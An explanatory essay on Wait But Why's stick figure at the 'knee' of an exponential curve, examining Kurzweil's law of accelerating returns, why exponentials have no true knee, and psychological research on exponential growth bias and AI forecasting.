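# Wait But Why's stick figure on the exponential curve, and the claim that people think in straight lines

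## What did the drawing show, and what was it used to argue?

Wait But Why is an American blog of very long essays with stick-figure drawings. Tim Urban, who writes and draws it, founded it with Andrew Finn in 2013, according to the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), which interviewed him on its podcast. After reading about artificial intelligence (AI) for three weeks, Urban posted a two-part essay on the subject. "The Road to Superintelligence" came out on 22 January 2015 and "Our Immortality or Extinction" on 27 January.

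The essay is about machines that might overtake humans within the reader's lifetime, but Urban first spends several pages on history. He argues that human progress has been speeding up for as long as humans have existed, and that people don't expect it to keep speeding up because they picture the future as a straight line extended from the past. The drawing at the top of the essay summarizes that argument.

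### The two graphs

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) begins with the question "What does it feel like to stand here?" and a graph. The graph plots human progress against time, with no numbers on either axis. The curve stays nearly flat for most of the graph's width, then turns almost straight up. A stick figure stands at the turn, just before the steep part.

Urban remarks that the figure's position looks like an intense place to be, but that on a graph of time you "can't see what's to your right". So the second graph leaves out everything to the right of the figure and keeps only the low, gently rising line behind it. Urban adds that standing there "probably feels pretty normal".

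Besides illustrating speed, the pair of graphs makes a sound point about evidence. Someone at the foot of the steep part and someone in the middle of a long flat stretch see the same thing when they look back, so neither can tell where they are from the feeling that things are normal. But the graphs also give no reason to think that people in 2015 were at the turn, so Urban has to argue for that in the text.

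The turn, where a plotted exponential seems to go from flat to steep, is commonly called the "knee of the curve". Urban doesn't use the word "knee" in the version of the first part that the technology site Gizmodo Australia republished.

### Two kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every equal stretch of time. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the time it takes to double stays constant. Suppose two quantities both start at 1, and one gains 1 every decade while the other doubles every decade. After one decade, both are 2. After five decades, the first is 6 and the second is 32. After ten, they are 11 and 1,024. After *t* decades, the first is 1 + *t* and the second is 2 to the power *t*.

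Urban takes his reason for expecting the second kind of growth from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil claims that technological progress speeds up because each advance gives society more knowledge and better tools for making the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Urban's example is that people made much more progress in the 19th century than in the 15th because they had more knowledge and better technology.

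### The Die Progress Unit

There is no agreed scale for human progress as a whole, so Urban invents one as a joke. He imagines taking a time machine to 1750, when nobody had electric power and all transport "ran on hay", and bringing a man back to 2015. The man sees cars on a highway, people who were across an ocean that morning, a musical performance from fifty years earlier, and a phone that takes pictures and marks its owner's position on a map. Urban thinks "mind-blowing" is too weak a word for what the man would feel, and that he might actually die.

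The man goes home to 1750 and wants to do the same to somebody else. He travels back about as far as he had come, to around 1500, and brings a man from there to 1750. The visitor learns surprising things about space and physics and has to revise his map of the world, but everyday life is familiar enough that he survives. To find someone the shock might kill, the man from 1750 has to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming and the first cities. A hunter-gatherer brought from that time probably dies when he sees empires, towering churches and ocean-going ships.

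The hunter-gatherer then goes back another 12,000 years, to 24,000 BC, and brings someone forward to his own time. The visitor's reaction is "Okay what's your point who cares." The hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to a person who has never come across fire or language, to find someone who would die of shock.

Urban calls the amount of progress that would make a time traveler die of shock a Die Progress Unit, or DPU. By his account, a DPU took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times. After the rise of farming it took about 12,000 years (nearer 14,000 by his own dates), and after the Industrial Revolution it took a couple of hundred.

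The argument depends on the trips on which nobody dies. If progress had kept a steady pace, 250 years of it would have shocked the man from 1500 about as much as 265 years shocked the man from 1750. Urban keeps the length of the trip roughly fixed, changes the starting point, and gets a different result. The comparison is sensibly designed, but he imagined every result. The results also depend on whose everyday life he has in mind. He brushes aside European conquest as "that new imperialism fad", and a resident of the Aztec capital in 1500 might not have taken the Mexico of 1750 so calmly.

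Urban also gives an example with a shorter timespan. In the 1985 film *Back to the Future*, a teenager named Marty McFly travels back to 1955, where he is surprised by soda prices, the slang, the newness of television and the lack of enthusiasm for loud electric guitar. Urban argues that a remake in which a teenager went from 2015 to 1985 could be much more fun, because the teenager would find no personal computers, internet or cell phones. (Shops did sell personal computers in 1985, but few households had one.) The example relies on the general claim that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous thirty years, which Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, called "heavily debated".

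Urban then applies the pattern to the future. If Kurzweil is right that the 21st century will bring 1,000 times the progress of the 20th, the next DPU might take only a couple of decades. In that case, Urban writes in the essay as reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, people in 2030 might be as stunned by their world as the man from 1750 was by 2015, and the world of 2050 might be barely recognisable.

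### Three reasons for disbelief

Urban expects his readers to answer all this with "nahhhhhhh", and he gives three explanations for why they would.

The drawing has come to stand for Urban's first point: "When it comes to history, we think in straight lines." People predict the next thirty years by looking at the last thirty and assuming about as much change again. The man from 1750 made this mistake when he went back to 1500 to find someone to shock. Urban adds that using the current rate of progress, instead of the average over the past thirty years, gives a better forecast that still falls far short.

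The doubling quantity from earlier shows the size of both errors. At the end of the fifth decade it stands at 32. A forecaster who expects the next five decades to repeat the previous five, which added 31, predicts 63. The cleverer forecaster expects each of the next five decades to add 16, as the latest one did, and predicts 112. The true figure is 1,024. Both use linear extrapolation, which means forecasting that the future will add the same amount of change per year as the past did. They differ only in which part of the past they measure.

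The second explanation is that recent history can mislead. A short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight, just as a small piece of a large circle does. Progress is also uneven. Following Kurzweil, Urban describes each new technology as an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as the technology matures. He puts the years from 1995 to 2007 in a period of rapid growth because they brought the spread of the internet, social networks and smartphones. The years from 2008 to 2015 seem less groundbreaking to him, and he warns that anyone who judges the pace of progress by them would miss a new spurt that "might be brewing right now".

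That is a fair warning about small samples. It also makes the argument hard to test, because a fast stretch counts as evidence of acceleration while a slow one counts as a pause between two S-curves. Urban doesn't say how long a slow stretch would have to last before it counted against the theory.

The third explanation is personal experience. People assume that change will continue at the rate they have lived through, and their experience limits what they can imagine. Urban borrows an illustration from Kurzweil, whose phone was a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had used at MIT forty years earlier, at about a millionth of the size and price. Few people could have pictured that phone in advance. Urban says that a reader who hears that people may live to 150 or 250 will likewise call the idea stupid, because everybody has always died. He replies that nobody had flown an aeroplane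 before aeroplanes were invented either. The comparison shows that something without precedent can still be possible, but it doesn't show that it is likely.

All three explain why people might disbelieve a true forecast, but they aren't evidence that the forecast is true. For evidence, Urban openly relies on the historical pattern. He argues that anyone who is "truly logical" and expects historical patterns to continue should expect far more change than feels natural. So he also extrapolates from the past, but he assumes the acceleration will continue, while the people he criticises assume the pace will stay the same.

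### From human history to machines

The rest of the first part applies the argument to AI. Urban sorts AI into artificial narrow intelligence, which does one kind of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches a human at all kinds of tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. In 2015 only the narrow kind existed. Urban uses the exponential argument at three points in the progression from narrow AI to superintelligence.

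Urban first applies the exponential curve to the price of computing. In the text that Gizmodo Australia republished, he uses Kurzweil's estimate that a human brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second, and asks when $1,000 will buy a computer that fast. He reckons that $1,000 bought a trillionth of that speed in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and about a thousandth in 2015, so it should buy a computer as fast as a brain by 2025. This is a factor of 1,000 per decade, or a doubling every year. But Urban introduces the figures with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling about every two years. That rate yields a factor of only 32 per decade and would move the date from 2025 to about 2035. He grants that computing power alone doesn't make a machine intelligent and that "no one really knows how to make it smart".

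Urban applies the drawing's point again when he explains why AGI could "creep up on us". With exponential growth, he writes, "what seems like a snail's pace of advancement can quickly race upwards". He had made the same point a few pages earlier about attempts to copy a brain in software. Researchers had started with a worm that has 302 neurons, while a human has some 100 billion, but he suggested that the project looks less hopeless if one imagines an ant coming next and then a mouse. (Muehlhauser replied that nobody had yet copied the worm's brain.) Urban also gives a reason AGI could creep up on us that doesn't depend on exponential growth. In software, he argues, a single insight can change the rate of progress overnight, as the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun suddenly made astronomy much easier.

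The last and boldest step is a machine whose task is to improve its own intelligence. It might start at the level of a dim human being and improve itself to Einstein's level. It would then be better at improving itself, so it would make bigger leaps, which would make the next leaps bigger still. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Urban calls it "the ultimate example of The Law of Accelerating Returns". In his scenario, it takes decades to build a machine with the understanding of a four-year-old. Within an hour of reaching that level, the machine has unified the two great theories of physics, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

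The second part of Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) opens with a summary much milder than the 90-minute scenario: past exponential progress suggests that AGI "might not be as far away as it seems". Urban has by now used the same shape for human progress over 100,000 years, the price of computing over thirty years, and the intelligence of one machine over an afternoon. Of the three, only computing has a measured series behind it. Even if the law of accelerating returns describes human history well, showing that a single machine would follow the same course, and at that speed, takes a further argument.

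### How the drawing and the story spread

Readers shared the essay quickly, though often without the drawing. Within two weeks, on 4 February 2015, the blogger Jason Kottke (2015) linked to it in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. He quoted the passage about the self-improving machine and left out the historical part. Gizmodo Australia's reprint, which Wait But Why permitted, omits the opening graphs and starts with the time machine.

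In March 2015, the futurist Gerd Leonhard posted *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy): The AI Revolution*, which consists of a short quotation and five of Urban's pictures. The pictures include both opening graphs and a third that projects human progress beyond the present day. Leonhard wrote that the illustrations "really nail the challenges of living in an exponential world". He treated the drawing as a picture of modern life in general, without relying on an argument about AI.

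People who worked on the risks of AI welcomed the essay as an introduction. Luke Muehlhauser was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studied how to make advanced AI safe. On 20 May 2015 Muehlhauser wrote that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to machine superintelligence since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier, and agreed with them in general before correcting a long list of details. The following month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks, recommended the posts on its website, where Guan (2015), in a piece titled *Wait But Why*, called them "a perfect primer for the layperson".

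Urban later retold the story in a lecture at the Wharton business school, which the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reported on. He made the man from 1750 George Washington and the man from 1500 Leonardo da Vinci, and he had "a hard time thinking da Vinci would die". He also explained people's disbelief a little differently, telling the audience that people are biased to think that "nothing that crazy is happening, because why would it be happening now?" This is a different error from drawing a straight line, because a person who makes it may understand exponential growth and still find it unlikely that the dramatic part would fall within their own lifetime.

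The blog's readers help explain why the essay has lasted. Sinow (2022), who interviewed Urban for the newsletter Tedium, wrote in *Tim, The Article* that they "feel a great need to show WBW to everyone they know". Ten years after the essay appeared, Rajiv Pant praised the essay's "clarity, depth, and accessibility" in *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), an article on his own site about the three levels of AI, from narrow to superintelligent.

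BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, assigns Urban's *The AI Revolution* in a course on AGI strategy. In the spring of 2026, the essay was one of the main readings on the intelligence explosion in *Unit 2*, which covered the drivers of AI progress. It was listed next to a piece on how short even the "long" forecasts for advanced AI had become. BlueDot Impact also offers an audio version of the essay, which it describes as a set of "historical analogies" for why AI might speed up faster than people expect. The recording's chapters begin with the time machine.

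## Does an exponential curve have a place where it turns steep?

Urban took both the curve and the complaint about straight lines from Kurzweil, who had published them fourteen years earlier in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil presented the law as a general one about evolution, and treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Urban describes one feedback, in which each advance helps to produce the next. Kurzweil also describes a second, in which people put more resources into a process such as computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the percentage rate of growth rises too. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, and Kurzweil expects another to take over.

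Kurzweil called this the "historical exponential" view and contrasted it with the "intuitive linear" view, his name for what Urban calls thinking in straight lines. Two of Urban's explanations for the mistake, personal experience and the way a short piece of the curve looks straight, already appear in Kurzweil's essay.

The knee appears in the book that followed, *The Singularity Is Near*, where Kurzweil (2005) defines it as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", shortly after which the trend becomes explosive. He wrote that the capacity of information technology was then beginning to reach the knee, as was the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another.

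### The arithmetic of the law

Kurzweil measures progress in years at the pace of the year 2000 and says that the pace doubles every decade, which is enough to check his figures. If *t* is the number of years after 2000, the pace is 2^(*t*/10). The progress in the first *T* years is the area under that curve, (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1), or about 14.4 × (2^(*T*/10) − 1).

| | Kurzweil's figure | With a steady ten-year doubling |
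|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century | 20 years (25 in the 2001 essay) | 14.4 years |
| Time for the next 20 years' worth | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Time for the 20 years' worth after that | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Time for a century's worth, from 2000 | 25 years | 30 years |
| Progress in the 21st century | about 20,000 years | about 14,800 years |
| 21st century compared with the 20th | about 1,000 times | 1,024 times |

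The differences are mostly rounding and don't affect the argument. Counting each decade as if it had run entirely at the speed it reached by its end gives his figures of 20 years, 25 years and 20,000 years.

The last row matters more, because Urban used the thousandfold figure to predict that the next DPU might take only a couple of decades. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, it doubles ten times in a century, so each decade of the 21st century must bring 2^10, or 1,024, times the progress of the same decade a hundred years before. The thousandfold claim is therefore the assumption of a ten-year doubling, restated for a century. With a doubling every twenty years, the multiple would be 32. Whether the claim is believable depends on how Kurzweil measured the doubling time.

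The sequence of 20, 14 and 7 years can also be misread as one that keeps halving. Under steady exponential growth, the intervals shrink more slowly. After 12.5 and 6.6 years, the next two portions of change, each equal to that of the whole 20th century, take 4.5 and 3.4 years. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to his book, instead continues the sequence by halving, to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on, until in the fifteenth cycle a century's change fits into about eight hours. He calls the result absurd. In 2028, roughly when his sequence reaches eight hours, that much change would still take more than two and a half years under steady exponential growth. Repeated halving belongs to a faster kind of growth, one that becomes infinite at a definite date.

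### Why the knee moves

Write the height of an exponential as *A*·e^(*kt*), where *A* is the height at time zero and *k* sets the speed of growth. Now stretch the curve vertically by a factor *c*:

*c* · *A*·e^(*kt*) = *A*·e^(*k*(*t* + (ln *c*)/*k*))

Multiplying an exponential curve with growth rate *k* by a constant *c* is the same as moving it sideways by (ln *c*)/*k* years. If the curve doubles every ten years, making it twice as tall is equivalent to sliding it ten years, and making it a thousand times as tall to sliding it almost exactly a hundred. Every hundred-year stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other, so the curve has no year where it turns steep.

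The curve still appears to turn steep. On a hundred-year plot, this curve reaches half its final height only at year 90, so nearly all the visible rise is near the right edge. On a two-hundred-year plot, the point at year 100, previously the highest, is at about a thousandth of the new height, or a fifth of a millimeter above the axis on a sheet 20 centimeters tall.

A drawn curve has one point where it bends most sharply, which some might call the knee. It falls at about year 67 in a square plot of the first hundred years, and at about year 157 in a square plot of two hundred years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve becomes a straight line.

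Amit Patel, who blogs as amitp (2005), noticed the problem on page 10 of Kurzweil's new book. "Exponential curves do not have knees," he wrote, and he asked why nobody was pointing this out. He had found one exception, the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had remarked that if you wait five years and plot the curve again, the apparent knee will have moved forward five years. Patel also called exponentials "scale-free", but a commenter named Keith Duggar corrected him. An exponential does have a natural scale, its doubling time, but it has no natural position. The doubling time determines how abrupt the bend looks on a given plot, but it doesn't give a date for the bend.

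In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, the physicist Theodore Modis printed the same exponential curve four times with different vertical scales. A reader would put the knee, the point where the curve seems to turn steep, at about time 70 in the first graph and at time 7 in the last. Modis concluded that Kurzweil's knee depends on when an observer judges the curve to have become high.

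Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used the objection against the singularity, a period that Kurzweil and others predict, when change will be so fast that it transforms human life. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), published on The Technium, Kelly argued that an observer at any date who plots an exponential up to the present will see it shoot upward at that date. He called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". A set of graphs by Philip Winston illustrates this well. The first graph rises almost vertically at its right-hand end. Each later graph adds ten years, and the part that had looked vertical now looks flat.

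Kelly's other example is weaker. Kurzweil had plotted major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic, and got a nearly straight line that stopped some decades before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, and it then indicated a singularity right now. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result by drawing the chart in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790). But a logarithmic scale of years before the present runs from 1,000 to 100 to 10 to 1 and never reaches zero, so the line heads for whatever date the person drawing it takes as "now", whether or not the growth was exponential. Kelly also writes of an "infinite slope" at the end of any exponential, but an exponential's slope is finite everywhere.

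### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that mathematically it "looks the same everywhere", and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He had already written in 2001 that the growth rates remain finite and that there is no mathematical break. He explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that is hard to see past from outside, rather than to a point of infinity. He also called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He said a straight line can be extended only on a chart with an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that new methods will be available to keep the growth going.

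He kept the claim that growth becomes explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 80 million. This second episode changed the world, though the two look identical on a logarithmic plot.

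This is a good reply, and it supports a version of the knee. A growing quantity can reach a level at which it starts to matter, but that level is set by something outside the curve. For the internet, it depends on how many people there are and how many of their friends, shops and employers are already online. Kurzweil's book has an even clearer example, a parable about a man who goes on vacation when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of his lake and comes home seven doublings later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The size of the lake determines when it is too late.

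The formula that rules out a knee also supports Kurzweil here. If a forecaster has the critical level wrong by a factor of *c*, the predicted date is wrong by (ln *c*)/*k*. For a network that doubles every year, a tenfold mistake about the level moves the date by only 3.3 years. A rough threshold can therefore give a fairly precise forecast, provided that somebody has measured the quantity and the growth continues. If doubling takes ten years, the same mistake moves the date by 33 years, which makes the forecast much less useful.

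The reply can't establish a knee for progress as a whole, because nodes and cheap computing have different thresholds, and there is no reason for all such thresholds to fall in the same decade. A commenter on Patel's post had defended the knee in much the same way the year before, as the point where a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, and conceded that this made it "a bit of a shaky point to predict the future from". In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also accepted this reading, as "a subjective definition carrying large uncertainties", then used it to argue that growth was nearing a ceiling.

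Urban's stick figure stands at the turn because of where Urban ended the curve. On a true exponential, he could have drawn a person from any period in the same spot by adjusting the vertical scale. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described this more accurately in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. In any year, a quantity that doubles every ten years will grow by 1,023 times its present level over the next century, and grew by just under its present level over the past century.

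But if the view is always the same, it can't show that the present is unusual. Altman opens the same post with "the takeoff has started", yet a smooth exponential has no takeoff. He does say that AI might speed up AI research and robots might build more robots, in which case "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". That could produce a takeoff, because the growth rate itself would rise and the curve would bend upward even on a logarithmic scale. Evidence for a takeoff would have to show that the growth rate is rising, which a steep-looking graph doesn't do.

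### Are the time traveler's intervals exponential?

We can use the DPU story to test whether steady exponential growth is the right shape, because Urban gives the length of each interval. The first is over 100,000 years, the second is about 14,000 by his dates, and the third is 265. The second is about 50 times as long as the third.

Suppose first that a time traveler dies when progress has multiplied by a fixed factor. A steady exponential grows by the same factor in equal times, so all three intervals should be the same length. The man from 1500 should have died, or come very close to it, when he was brought to 1750, but in the story he is fine.

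Suppose instead that what kills is a fixed amount of progress, *D*. This is kinder to Urban, since an exponential adds the same amount in less and less time. Let the level at the start of the first interval be *P*. The later boundaries are then at *P* + *D*, *P* + 2*D* and *P* + 3*D*, and the lengths of the second and third intervals are

ln[(*P* + 2*D*)/(*P* + *D*)] / *k* and ln[(*P* + 3*D*)/(*P* + 2*D*)] / *k*.

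The second interval is longest relative to the third when *P* is close to zero, where the ratio is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7, whatever the growth rate. The first interval can be made as long as we like by starting the curve closer to zero, so an exponential can fit the 100,000 years but not the 14,000. If the third interval is 265 years, the second can be at most about 450, so the man from 1750 would only have to go back to around the year 1300 to find his victim, not to a time before farming.

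Urban's story has no trip from 1300, because he jumps from 1500 to 12,000 BC. If somebody from 1300 would also have died of shock in 1750, the story could just about fit steady exponential growth. But Urban says that a DPU took about 12,000 years after the rise of farming, and his figures imply faster-than-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate itself rises.

Some curves of that kind do have a special date. The simplest is the hyperbola, *C*/(*T* − *t*), which doubles whenever the time left until *T* halves and becomes infinite at *T*. If each DPU multiplies progress by the same factor, a hyperbola fitted to Urban's last two intervals gives a next DPU of about five years, then one of about five weeks, and infinite progress in 2020. Urban made no such forecast, and his dates are guesses in a joke, but this failed prediction shows how much the choice of curve matters.

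Real data can fail in the same way. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve close to a hyperbola to two thousand years of human population, and found that it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A hyperbola with that date doubles between 1826 and 1926 and again by 1976. This was a good fit for a long time, as the actual population was about 1 billion early in the 19th century, 2 billion in the late 1920s and 4 billion in the mid-1970s. The next doubling was due in 2001 but came in 2022. The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found exponential growth at first, then faster growth, and a hyperbola only from around 1700, which would approach infinity in 2030.

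Kurzweil also claims faster-than-exponential growth in places. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upward. Before 1950, speed per dollar doubled every three years; by 1966 it doubled every two years, and by 2001 every year. He calls this "double" exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Growth of this kind could make Urban's early intervals as long as the story requires. But it doesn't fit the arithmetic of the centuries, which uses a constant doubling time of ten years.

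### A vertical axis with no unit

These tests all require "human progress" to be a quantity that can double or grow by *D*. Computing speed per dollar is such a quantity, but nobody has a unit for progress as a whole. Without a unit, the shape of the curve carries no information, because respacing the marks on the vertical axis can make any line that keeps rising straight or exponential. The only claim left is that later periods have more progress than earlier ones, which a person who thinks in straight lines also believes.

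Kurzweil's graph of linear and exponential growth, which has "Knee of curve" printed on it, plots "technology capability" on a scale from 0 to 160 with no units. More recently, in August 2026, Elon Musk posted a bar chart of AI as "a supersonic tsunami" with no vertical axis. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk’s AI Graph Means*, Novak (2026) traced it to a near-identical chart that apparently showed one company's revenue.

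Modis tried to measure change. He collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe from other people's lists, grouped them into 28, and assumed that each was about equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change is proportional to one divided by that time. The resulting curve, plotted in "arbitrary units", rises steeply. It shows how closely the milestones are spaced, which depends on who chooses them. Modis saw this problem himself. Someone had recently told him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He thought that people's better memory for recent events might alone produce the exponential pattern.

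## Do people think in straight lines, and is an exponential the right correction?

Urban's complaint about straight lines combines two claims: that people underestimate a quantity even when they can see that it grows exponentially, and that they expect technology to change more slowly than it will. Psychologists have tested the first claim for fifty years, and it is largely true. Experiments with made-up numbers can't settle the second, because it concerns forecasts of the real world, where the growth may not continue.

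### Curves that are too shallow

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias". In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a short series of yearly figures, presented as an index of pollution. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives a similar series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the series should reach 22,026. In the 1975 experiment, about two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure.

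The wrong answers followed a pattern. If the true series multiplies by e^*b* every year, people continue it as if it multiplied by *α*·e^(*βb*). *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that *α* was 1 or a little more and *β* was typically below 0.2. In the series above, *b* is 1, so with *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, a person expects growth of 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent and predicts about 400. A straight line through the last two figures gives 613. People do curve their forecasts upward, but so slightly that they can end up no higher than a straight line would.

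A more recent experiment allows the same comparison. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. They told one group the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time. The straight-line column below is this report's own calculation, and it assumes that every day brings as many new cases as the stated rate gives on the first day.

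| Growth as described | Share of biased answers | Median answer | Straight line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 3,600 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 4,600 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 8,600 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 10,700 | 997,376 |

Every median answer is above the straight line, but at 26 percent a day the median is too low by a factor of 67.

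The result is similar with graphs. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number. The scatterplots varied in noise and had either linear or logarithmic vertical axes. People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential ones. Their errors suggested that they sometimes mistook an exponential for a quadratic, a curve that rises with the square of time. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, had similarly found that a polynomial described people's estimates of rising prices better than an exponential with the wrong growth rate. "We think in straight lines" is therefore a fair summary of the size of the error, but not of the shape of people's estimates, which do curve.

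In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using an American survey. Interviewers had asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in twelve monthly installments, guess the total they would pay, and then say what interest rate that implied. Someone who guesses $1,200 is likely to say 20 percent. The true rate is about 35 percent, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month and so owes $1,000 only at the start. Almost everybody gave too low a rate, and the households with the largest errors borrowed more and saved less. The bias therefore goes along with costly decisions, though a person can get the furniture question wrong just by forgetting that the debt shrinks.

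In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies on Americans' estimates of the spread of COVID-19. People underestimated it, conservatives more than liberals. Instructions on how to avoid the error raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing.

### What reduces the error

The table suggests that stating growth as a doubling time reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. At the faster rate, the median answer rises from 15,000 to 256,000. Neither wording helped much when Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26 to 9 percent. The correct answer is 986,330, but the median guess was 8,600 in the group given growth rates and 82,000 in the group given doubling times. People are worse at judging a change in the growth rate than at judging growth itself. This matters for the AI argument because Urban's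 self-improving machine depends on a rising growth rate.

A logarithmic axis can help people predict exponential growth, but people can also misread it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler and colleagues showed 20 epidemic curves to each of 122 people. Predictions were far too low on linear axes, especially when the epidemic was well advanced, and close to correct on logarithmic axes. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people who saw a logarithmic axis misread its small tick marks as evenly spaced, had more trouble describing the data, and overestimated future growth. With a linear axis, about 90 percent read the present values correctly, but about 40 percent chose wrongly when comparing the curves' future growth.

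Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data doesn't help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of their Errors?*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that a pocket calculator helps with arithmetic mistakes but not with conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works. Inverting the series helps much more. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people judge a falling series far more accurately than a rising one. Someone picturing the future of computing might therefore do better to ask what a fixed amount of computing will cost than how much $1,000 will buy.

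### From the laboratory to real forecasts

In these experiments, the correct answer is the value the exponential gives. A participant who expects the pollution index to stop at 400 is wrong about the series but may have a sensible view of pollution, which can't multiply by 2.7 every year for long. Timmers and Wagenaar noted that they weren't suggesting such processes always grow exponentially. Finding out whether people underestimate technology requires comparing their forecasts with what happened.

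Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts that were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world reached that level by 2016. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the agency kept predicting that yearly additions would level off, and they kept growing. Constant yearly additions make total capacity rise in a straight line, so this was linear extrapolation in the strict sense. But the agency's analysts know how compound growth works. Their main scenario was based on policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and those policies kept changing while panels kept getting cheaper.

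Alexander's other example fits Urban's explanation even less well. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly forecast that the fall would slow down, but the rates kept falling at a constant pace. Extending a straight line would have given a more accurate forecast. In both cases, the forecasters expected an unusual trend to return soon to something more normal, and that expectation can make a forecast wrong whether the trend is straight or curved.

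In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected probability forecasts of the best scores that AI models would reach by June 2025 on three tests: competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension of long passages. When it checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that experts had given the scores models actually achieved probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent. The superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

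These forecasters expected too little. Still, a test score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Participants in the same tournament also expected too much from clean-energy technologies such as hydrogen made with renewable power. A general habit of thinking in straight lines would not produce errors in both directions.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* nevertheless blames "exponential blindness" for the repeated underestimates of AI. That may be right for many members of the public, but it is hard to apply to people who study an exponential for a living, and they can also guess its growth rate too low. The researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) works at METR, a non-profit that tracks the growth of AI models' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes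 at a set success rate. By February 2026, the researcher already felt that the forecasts they had made on 14 January for the whole year were "much too conservative".

Experts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon and Newell had just seen rapid early progress and expected the remaining problems to be of the same kind.

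Kurzweil's record is the most direct test of the advice to think exponentially. He made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade a large sample of Kurzweil's predictions for that year, and they found about as many wrong as right. For 2019, the volunteers graded 105 predictions and judged more than half plainly false. Kurzweil had expected that by then keyboards would be rare and people would routinely use displays built into glasses and contact lenses. An exponential can accurately describe the price of computing without predicting when people will give up their keyboards.

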